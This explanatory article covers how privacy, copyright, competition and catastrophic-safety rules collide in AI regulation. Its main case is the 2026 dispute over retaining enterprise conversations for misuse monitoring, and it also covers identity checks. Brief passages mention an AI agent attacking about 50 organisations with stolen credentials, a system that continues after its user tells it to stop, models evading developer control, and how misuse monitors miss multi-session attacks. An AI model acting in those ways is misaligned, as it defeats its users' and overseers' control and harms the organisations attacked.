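# Conflicts between privacy, competition, copyright and catastrophic-safety aims in AI rules

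## What do the four aims require, and when do they conflict?

Much of the law that artificial intelligence (AI) developers face serves four aims: protecting personal data, protecting authors' works, keeping markets competitive, and preventing catastrophic harm. Laws on privacy, copyright and competition are older than today's AI systems, and they apply to AI because developers gather data, copy works and compete for customers. Laws on catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass deaths or loss of control over AI, date from the 2020s. Legislators wrote each body of law for its own problem, and a rule that serves one aim can undermine another. For example, a company that deletes its users' conversations to protect their privacy may also delete the only evidence that one of them was preparing an attack.

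### Personal data

The leading privacy law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* lists seven principles. Purpose limitation means that an organisation may use personal data only for a specific purpose, which it must state when it collects the data. Data minimisation means that it should collect and keep only the data it needs for that purpose. Storage limitation means that it may not keep the data for longer than the purpose requires. The remaining principles concern lawful and fair handling, accuracy, security and accountability. The University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles* reproduces the wording of the accountability principle, under which an organisation must "be able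 to demonstrate" that it complies.

These principles apply to an AI developer at two stages. The text it gathers from the web to train a model contains names, opinions and life histories, and so do customers' later conversations with the model. Purpose limitation is hard to apply to training, because a general-purpose model has no single use that the developer could have named in advance.

The European Commission has proposed to make data protection law easier to reconcile with AI development through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not depend on consent, to train and run AI systems. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data. According to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a campaign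 group that opposes the whole package, a first compromise among the member states' governments dropped several GDPR changes but left the provisions on AI development unresolved. By mid-2026 the GDPR changes were moving more slowly than parallel changes to the EU's AI Act, according to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026).

### Authors' works

Copyright gives authors, and the publishers who acquire their rights, control over copying. Training a model involves copying because the developer has to assemble the works as data a computer can process. The developer therefore needs either permission or an exception. In the United States, the main exception that might apply is fair use, which allows some uses without permission. Courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect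 on the market for it.

EU law has a text and data mining exception instead. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. Research organisations may copy for scientific research despite an opt-out. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, adds duties for providers of general-purpose models. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs, and must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what it trained on. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some technical paperwork, but not from these two copyright duties.

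### Competition

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition and prohibits a powerful company from abusing its position to keep rivals out. These prohibitions are in sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 in the United States, and in Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union in the EU. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as per se illegal, condemning them without considering their reasons or effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Congress can also pass an antitrust exemption, a statute that shields specified conduct between competitors.

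An AI developer may not fix prices with its rivals, and it takes a legal risk if it agrees with them on when to release new models. A dominant developer may not use its control of chips, cloud services or data to shut others out. Size alone is lawful, however, so competition law only partly serves the competition aim. The cost of the technology or of complying with other regulations can increase market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, without anyone breaking competition law.

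### Catastrophic harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

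A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

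Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Only these developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The statute lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires a provider to evaluate its model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware against intruders. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the Commission presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and can designate other models. This threshold is a tenth of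 California's, so a model can fall under Article 55 but outside SB 53. The EU's concept of risk is also broader than California's, since systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", which covers privacy as well as catastrophe.

Both statutes contain concessions to competition. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but noted that their models might pose catastrophic risks later. SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that, if the state funds it, would widen access to AI hardware. The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists support for innovation among its subjects, with a focus on small and medium-sized companies.

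### Three kinds of conflict

In a strict conflict, two laws require the same company to do opposite things, as when a court in a copyright case orders a developer to keep chat logs that a privacy law requires it to erase. Such conflicts are rarer than they seem because legislators often write exceptions. The GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data needed for legal claims, and SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document to comply with another law. Where there is no exception, a legislature or court has to decide which law takes priority.

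More often, a company obeys every law and one of the aims suffers anyway. For instance, if a safety law requires an expensive test before each release, competition can suffer because only rich developers can afford to comply. This kind of damage is hard to prove because it consists of companies that never started and research that nobody did, and there is no violation for a court to find.

Other conflicts disappear once someone redesigns the rule or the technology. For example, a regulator can learn how often people try to misuse a model from anonymised totals, without seeing their conversations. Similarly, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information about safety incidents from 2027. But totals cannot identify an attacker. Technical fixes also cost money, which burdens small developers most, so a fix that reconciles privacy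 with safety can create a new conflict with competition. People therefore disagree about which kind of conflict they are looking at, and the answer often depends on what engineers can build and at what price.

### Mismatched rules and competing values

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by a group mostly at Stanford University, distinguishes vertical from horizontal misalignment. Engineers speak of an alignment problem when an AI system pursues something other than what people wanted from it, and Guha and colleagues argue that regulation has the same defect. A legislator turns a value into a regulatory objective and hopes it will lead companies to behave in a certain way. Vertical misalignment is a break in that chain, so that the rule does not reduce the harm it targets. Horizontal misalignment is a conflict between two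 values, each of which may have a good rule behind it.

Their example of a broken chain concerns differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual. How much it protects people depends on two numerical settings, and with large enough values it protects nobody. If a law required the technique but didn't specify the settings, organisations could comply fully without protecting anyone's privacy. Their example of a clash of values comes from the US government. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to minimise the personal data they hold, while a presidential order required them to assess racial disparities in their programmes, which takes demographic data. Of 25 agencies, 21 reported data problems that impeded the assessments.

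The two faults call for different responses, and it makes sense to look for a mismatch first. If a safety rule does not make anyone safer, it has no benefit to weigh against the harm it does to competition or privacy. Guha and colleagues make this case about biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and received the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues compared the answers with Wikipedia articles and found substantially similar pointers there. They suggested that stricter control of laboratories and of companies that synthesise DNA might achieve more than limits on language models.

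The central question is how much a model adds to what a person could find without it. The answer changes with each generation of models, so a comparison using the chatbots of 2023 cannot settle it for the far more capable systems of 2026. SB 53 puts the same test into law by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

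Guha and colleagues then examined the four kinds of rule that American legislators most often propose. They found both faults in each.

Disclosure rules, which make developers publish information about their systems, are the easiest to enact. But the information may be impossible to collect, because developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It may also be impossible to check. Disclosure can compromise privacy if it exposes sensitive material in training data, and it can help people manipulate a system. It can also weaken competition. Fernando Luco's 2019 study of petrol stations, which Guha and colleagues cite, found that compulsory price disclosure had this effect, particularly in poorer areas.

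Registration sends information to the government instead of the public. It gives regulators a list to match incident reports against, and Colleen Honigsberg has found that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. But if registration applies only above a threshold, companies can design products to stay below it. When the US restricted exports of fast chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell under the limit. Heavy registration duties could also drive out the independent researchers who supply much of what regulators know about AI models.

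Licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before it builds or releases a model, conflicts most sharply with competition. Established companies can afford an application more easily than newcomers, and they can lobby over the conditions. The group's earlier summary, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), warned that a licence scheme might also harm safety by impeding useful research. The evidence is an analogy with medicines, for which Guha and colleagues cite one estimate that puts the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers all research and development, much of which a company would pay for without any regulator, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a licence. Guha and colleagues also note that a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only companies with very large numbers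 of users, so it would not have covered OpenAI just before the company released ChatGPT.

Audits check a system against a standard, but there is a lack of agreed standards and of auditors with no ties to the companies they examine. An audit that rewards data minimisation can make it harder to test the same system for bias. Audits are also expensive, which burdens small companies most. Evidence from financial accounting suggests that overseeing auditors helps but does not eliminate deficient audits. The US board that inspects company audits expected to find deficiencies in 40 per cent of those it reviewed for 2022.

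Guha and colleagues still see a role for government in regulating AI. They recommend outside audits under public supervision. They also recommend reports of harmful incidents, because regulators cannot match a rule to a harm they know little about. They warn legislators against enacting only a list of fine-sounding principles. If legislators do not choose between privacy and accuracy, or between openness and control, government agencies and the companies themselves will have to.

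The four aims form six pairs. In each case below, the people who gain from a rule are mostly not the people who lose by it.

| Pairing | A case | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and safety | A provider keeps conversations so that it can detect dangerous misuse | People whom an undetected attacker could harm | Ordinary users, whose private conversations stay on file |
| Copyright and privacy | A publisher that is suing a developer demands users' chat logs as evidence | The publisher, which can search the logs for copies of its works | Users who expected the logs to disappear |
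| Copyright and competition | Developers have to buy licences to train on protected works | Rights holders, and developers that can afford the fees | Small developers |
| Privacy and competition | Privacy rules stop a large platform from passing user data to rivals | The platform, and users who want their data to stay where it is | New companies that need the data to compete |
| Safety and competition | Competition law deters rival developers from agreeing to delay a risky model | Customers, who get new models sooner | People exposed to the risk |
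| Copyright and safety | Copyright's ban on breaking digital locks deters outsiders from testing a model | The developer, which decides who may test | Independent researchers, and the public that relies on their findings |

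## Does catching dangerous misuse require keeping users' conversations?

AI providers monitor how people use their models, with software or human reviewers, to detect attempts at serious harm. Many business customers have negotiated zero data retention, a contract or setting under which the provider stores neither the customer's prompts nor the model's replies. Providers can still detect misuse under this arrangement when a single request reveals the danger, because software can inspect each request as it arrives and keep nothing. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that inspecting requests without storing them was no longer enough for their most capable models, but they disagreed about who should hold the conversations.

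### Why a single request can look harmless

In *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Axios reported an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. Security engineers ask such questions every day, but together the questions may suggest that someone is preparing a break-in.

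Stolen accounts pose a similar problem. A thief using an employee's login may send requests that would be normal from someone else in the company, so a monitor has to compare them with the account's usual activity. Anthropic said in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

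AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, spread the evidence of misuse across more agents and sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, described an operation that Anthropic had documented in September, in which an agent attacking roughly 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. An agent can also go wrong without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the case of a system that carries on after its user has told it to stop. A monitor needs both the order and the system's later actions to recognise this.

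A system therefore cannot detect behaviour over time without storing some information, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, pointed out in the Chinese trade press article *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026). A provider could keep only a risk score or a short summary of each request and delete the full text. But software writes the summary before anyone knows which details will matter, whereas an investigator with the full text can reread it in the light of later events.

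### What data protection law allows

Data minimisation and storage limitation, two of the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, count against storing conversations in case they prove useful. Article 6 requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. For misuse monitoring, the most likely ground is legitimate interest. This ground covers only processing that is necessary for that interest, and it does not apply if the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it.

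Much therefore depends on the word "necessary". The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, argues for a flexible reading in *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025). It points out that the GDPR does not forbid large datasets, but accepts that processing is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same result. In one of its examples, a pharmaceutical company wanted the records of every active patient at the medical centres taking part in a prostate cancer research project, although most of them did not have the disease. The French data protection authority refused because the scale was disproportionate.

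Keeping every conversation to find a few attackers also means storing the words of many people, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong, but a provider can't narrow what it keeps the way a medical centre can. The medical centre can send only the records of patients it knows have cancer. A provider may need to look back over an attacker's earlier requests, and when those requests arrive it can't yet tell that they come from an attacker.

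The centre also proposes a necessity test in five steps: define the purpose, consider less intrusive alternatives, show that the amount of data is needed, limit how long it is kept, and review the decision. Storing conversations for 30 days does well on the first step. It does less well on duration, because Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that should be 30 days instead of 10. The result of the alternatives step can change with technology. Once a provider can monitor equally well without holding readable conversations itself, its own copy is no longer necessary.

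### The 2026 dispute

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly on cybersecurity and biology. From that day the company required all prompts to these "Mythos-class" models, and all their replies, to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the same rule to any later model with similar capabilities.

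The research firm Forrester told its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, with no opt-out. It also noted that nothing changed for consumer subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. A business could keep zero retention only by staying with older models.

Many companies use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers. AWS's *Data retention* told them that to use Fable 5 they had to choose a setting that instructed AWS to keep their data and share it with the model's provider. InfoQ (2026) reported a complaint that security teams had received no notice, and that AWS had explained how to block the setting across an organisation only in an obscure part of its documentation. AWS later changed its position, and its European documentation,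 *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, now says that AWS stores and processes the retained data itself, without passing them to the model's developer.

Anthropic withdrew the new models on 12 June after the US government intervened, and restored them on 1 July. Lutkus (2026) warned in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that the retention rule was still in force.

Regulated businesses objected most. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted their use inside the company. Willing also wrote that storing proprietary data breaches the GDPR. This overstates the law, because the GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets, and permits necessary retention. But customers did face practical obstacles. They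 told Anthropic that they had to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts whenever another company held their data, and that rules limit who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports.

In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic called retaining users' conversations essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but conceded that it would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. OpenAI did not, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across conversations while keeping the promise of zero retention.

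On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps monitoring records in the customer's own cloud account. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the largest US banks. The centre's president, Scott DePasquale, said the eight helped define who holds the data and the keys, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*).

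Anthropic moved the data but kept its 30-day retention requirement, as iTnews' *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy* made clear. Willing's headline wrongly described the company as dropping the requirement. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with true zero retention.

Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Two days later, Pogorelec described a public beta on Anthropic's own platform, on its version for AWS, on Bedrock and on Google Cloud. Microsoft's Foundry was due to follow.

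In early December 2026, the same models were available under three arrangements. Some businesses were joining the beta, while others still had temporary zero retention, which ends on 31 December on Bedrock. Everyone else had 30-day retention, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* confirmed that the June policy continues for non-enterprise subscribers. OpenAI had planned to start rolling out its system and to publish a technical paper in September, but it is unclear how far it had got by December.

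### Where the conversations go

The designs differ in where conversations are held, who can read them, and what the provider learns when software raises an alarm. All require the model to run on computers that the provider or a cloud company controls, so none works for open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

| Design | Where conversations remain | Who can read them | What the provider receives |
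|---|---|---|---|
| Screening each request, with zero data retention | Nowhere, once the model has replied | Nobody | The result of each check |
| 30-day retention (Anthropic, June) | With Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud company | Automated systems, and a few approved reviewers | The text of the conversations |
| Private Safety Processing (OpenAI, previewed in August) | With the customer or, in an option under development, with OpenAI but locked with the customer's keys | Automated systems, and the customer | The category and severity of each alert |
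| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic, beta in November) | In the customer's own cloud storage | Automated systems, and the customer | Anthropic has described alerts to the customer only |

Under 30-day retention, software searches the stored traffic for patterns of misuse. If it flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, which creates a log entry that the reviewer cannot alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. This design weakens detection the least because a reviewer can read what came before and after a suspicious request, clear an innocent user, or discover an attack method that the software was not looking for.

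Private Safety Processing starts with the same checks on each request that zero-retention customers already had. Automated systems then examine related interactions together, using content that stays on the customer's infrastructure or in encrypted storage at OpenAI. When they identify a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets a narrow signal, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is false can check its own records and choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

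OpenAI's staff can therefore no longer read a flagged conversation on their own initiative. If the customer does not cooperate, staff must act on a category and a severity rating. Gogia said that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps prompts and replies in storage that the customer rents from a cloud company and can encrypt with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, it contains no prompts or replies, and the customer's security team can load it into its existing alert tools. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the conversations. On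 Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring. Anthropic charges nothing, but the customer pays for storage.

This design gives up some protection because it relies on the customer to act on the alarm. A bank warned about a stolen login has good reason to deal with it, but the design protects less well when the customer itself is the danger. It therefore depends on which customers Anthropic makes eligible, and on Anthropic knowing who they are. Storing each customer's data separately also makes it harder to compare traffic between customers, as an investigator would want to do in a case like the one involving 50 organisations.

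Changing where conversations are stored solves only part of the privacy problem, because the storage limitation principle concerns how long personal data exist as well as who has them. When a European bank switches from zero retention to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, no additional company holds the data, but the bank keeps 30 days of conversations that it might not otherwise have kept and has to justify that itself.

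Customers also have to trust that the provider's employees do not read the conversations its software monitors. Encryption with the customer's keys does not prove this, since the monitoring software must be able to read the text in some form. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, proposed technical guarantees in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX. The talk discussed confidential computing, in which a processor handles data in a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot inspect, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which software is running there. Tetali listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Updates are a problem because no outsider has yet checked the new version.

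### The exception for images of child abuse

Zero data retention has always had exceptions. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Even for customers with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse, for human review and reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI's announcement mentions this exception only in a footnote. AWS follows a similar practice on Bedrock, where it may block the request, store and review the flagged material only to determine whether it shows abuse, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

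This exception is much narrower than 30-day retention because a single image can be illegal in itself. Software can assess it on arrival, so the provider need not keep anyone's other conversations. A similar duty to report planned cyberattacks would be harder to legislate, since the evidence may be many requests that are each lawful.

### Whose conversations would people read?

The accuracy of the filters matters as much as where the data are stored. Suppose that people hold 100 million conversations a day with a provider's models, and that 10 of these are serious attempts to cause harm. A very good filter might catch 99 per cent of the serious attempts and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would find about 10 real cases a day, but it would also flag about 100,000 innocent conversations, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

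If people had to read every flagged conversation and spent five minutes on each, the provider would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. In a year they would read over 36 million innocent conversations.

Suppose a second filter of the same quality checks everything the first one flagged. If its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the 100,000 false alarms, which leaves 100. It also flags almost all the real cases. Reviewers then have about 110 conversations to read each day, and roughly one in 11 is a serious attempt.

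| Filters | Serious attempts found | Innocent conversations flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | About 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, with independent mistakes | About 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | About 10 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The third row is there because it is hard to make the two filters independent. If engineers train both on similar examples, both will react to the same words. The first filter flags a nurse asking about lethal doses, a novelist plotting a poisoning and an engineer testing a company's defences, and the second is likely to flag them for the same reasons. False alarms are therefore concentrated among people whose work or interests resemble an attacker's, and the same people may trigger them repeatedly.

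A second filter's judgements are more independent of the first's if it uses different evidence, such as the account's history. For example, an engineer who asks about a vulnerability today may have spent three weeks repairing the same company's software. Retention can therefore help privacy, because storing more conversations for machines to compare can reduce the number that people read. According to Forrester, Anthropic gave reducing false positives as one of its reasons for the June rule. OpenAI also argues that context helps to tell legitimate work from misuse.

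A provider could also store only the conversations that a filter has flagged. AWS does this on Bedrock for most OpenAI models, keeping flagged traffic for up to 30 days, but it keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1. With the numbers above, storing only flagged traffic would reduce the amount of stored data a thousandfold. But it would lose the requests that look harmless on their own, which were the reason for keeping conversations.

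Human reading is also only one possible response to a flag. On some topics Fable 5 passes a request to a weaker model instead of answering it, which Anthropic estimated at launch happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A filter this blunt would be intolerable if each flag sent a conversation to a reviewer, but here a false alarm means that the user gets a weaker answer and no reviewer reads the conversation.

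Zero retention and customer-controlled storage are available mainly to businesses, and OpenAI's private system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. So the conversations that a provider's own reviewers can still read come disproportionately from individuals and small firms, who cannot negotiate other terms.

### Studying misuse in the aggregate

Some safety questions can be answered without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, described in 2024, to study how people use its models. A model extracts general features from each conversation, such as its topic. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model describes each group, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system discards very small groups, because a description of two or three conversations might identify someone, and analysts see only the groups that remain.

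A tool of this kind can show that a certain type of fraud is spreading, or that a filter keeps flagging a harmless kind of request. This can help groups such as Anthropic's Safeguards team, introduced in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), decide what to look for. It would not find the 10 attempts in the calculation above. Ten conversations in 100 million are likely to fall below the minimum group size or disappear inside a larger group, and the privacy rule would then hide the attackers too. Clio also works only on conversations that someone has kept, at least briefly.

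### Objections to keeping conversations

A store of conversations is a target for thieves. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which generally favours flexible rules, agrees that keeping less data reduces exposure to breaches. At 100 million conversations a day, a 30-day store would hold three billion. Logging reviewers' access doesn't stop an intruder who gets in another way. Customer-controlled storage is safer in one respect, because a thief would have to break into each customer's account separately. But it makes every customer responsible for guarding a sensitive archive, and some will do it worse than Anthropic or AWS would.

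Critics also fear function creep, in which an organisation gathers data for one purpose and gradually starts using it for others. Forrester noted that the 30-day period matched a window in a White House order on AI, and called safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" adjacent concepts. The match is weak evidence for this fear, because the order concerns early government access to models, not to users' conversations.

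Changes in Anthropic's own wording are more revealing. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* ruled out staff access unless a conversation had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The current version permits human review through "a controlled access path" and mentions flagging as an example. The exception to deletion after 30 days used to cover data that are "part of a safety investigation" and now covers data that the automated systems have flagged. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still refers to an investigation, so the company may not have intended to change its practice. But filters flag far more conversations than staff can investigate, and a provider that kept every flagged conversation would keep mostly false alarms.

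Anthropic promises not to train models on the retained data without permission. In Europe, the GDPR's purpose limitation principle would also restrict new uses of the data. A provider would have no data to hand over if it kept none, but neither safeguard settles what happens if a court orders it to preserve or hand over what it holds.

People may also avoid asking legitimate questions if they think someone could read them. A patient might not describe symptoms, and a journalist might not test an idea about a powerful company. There is evidence of this among organisations from the 2026 dispute, when law firms, hospitals and banks kept sensitive work away from the new models and Microsoft limited its own employees' use. This is weak evidence about individuals, because Anthropic was already storing consumers' conversations before June, so comparing their use before and after wouldn't show the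 effect of storage. Moving the archive to an employer's cloud might not reassure employees either, since they may worry more about their employer than about Anthropic.

The weakest part of the case for retention is the lack of public numbers. Anthropic referred to "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but did not say how many attacks its stored conversations had helped it catch, or how many of those it would have missed by screening requests one at a time. The operation against 50 organisations shows that attacks can span many sessions, but not that a 30-day archive exposed this one. Providers have good reasons to keep details from attackers, but totals would reveal little. A provider could publish how many serious cases only cross-request monitoring revealed, and how many conversations its staff had read to find them.

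Anthropic's own conduct since September is also relevant. It let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for months while it finished the new system. These customers are less likely than the general public to include attackers, and Anthropic kept screening each request and reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement if anyone misused it. Still, Anthropic would not have made the offer if it believed that no customer could be served safely without keeping their conversations. The argument for retention is therefore stronger for unknown customers than for known ones.

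## Should people have to prove who they are to use a powerful model?

If providers can offer more privacy to customers whose identities they know, they have a reason to verify identities. Under know-your-customer rules, banks already check a client's identity, and often the purpose of the account, before opening it. Governments introduced these rules to fight money laundering and terrorist financing (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025).

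Identity checks in AI apply to two groups. One is customers who rent large amounts of computing power, which they could use to train a dangerous model. The other is people who want to use an existing model with dangerous biological or cyber abilities. Governments have mostly discussed checks on computing customers, and the US has not brought its proposal into force. AI companies run the checks on model users, and these checks have spread quickly since 2025.

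### Checks on buyers of computing power

Most developers rent the chips they train on from cloud companies. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim therefore proposed, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), that cloud companies check customers who use more than a set amount of computation for training, known as a compute threshold. They left room to extend the scheme to technology companies that train models on their own machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further, proposing that cloud companies log how each identified customer uses their machines and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified.

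The US government came close to a rule of this kind. In January 2021 a presidential order required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. A second order, in 2023, added concerns about AI training. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024.

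*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. They would also have had to record the IP address, date and time of each login, and identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a corporate customer. They would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last active, with no maximum. They would also have had to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

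The proposal exempted Americans, but a cloud company would have had to find out which customers were American, so everyone would have had to answer some questions. The login records would also have shown when and where foreign customers worked over a period of years.

The department never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. AGORA's copy, collected in March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, and no notice of adoption or withdrawal seems to have followed.

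Even a strict rule on computing power would miss someone who plans an attack with an existing model, because asking a model questions takes very little computation. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to specific models, with an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone instead of sorting users by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that sorting is hard because many requests come from a company's software, and the provider cannot see which employee is behind them.

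Approving organisations proved easier. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos about a week before it lifted the order.

### Checks on users of powerful models

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organisation that wanted to use advanced models through OpenAI's programming interface had to submit someone's government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now sets a stricter limit of one account or organisation per person.

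Anthropic asks for identification when people use certain capabilities, or during what it calls routine integrity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona Identities, a verification company, collects and holds the photographs of the user's ID and face. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can open the records, for example to review an appeal, but does not store copies.

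These checks show that a person matches a document, but not whether someone who asks about malicious software is defending a hospital or attacking one. Both companies therefore run trusted-access programmes, in which they also ask applicants where they work and what they intend to do. In return, the companies' filters block less of the applicants' work.

| Programme | Who can join | What applicants provide | What they gain |
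|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Individuals, for the lowest of three tiers; organisations, for all three | Identity, a description of their security work, and a promise to meet security requirements | Fewer blocks on cyber work, with models up to Mythos 5.1 |
| Daybreak Trusted Access (OpenAI) | Individuals, for the Blue tier; organisations, for Blue or Red | Identity, and details of their defensive work | Fewer refusals on some models with Blue, and on the strongest with Red |
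| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution | Use of OpenAI's main models for approved biology research |

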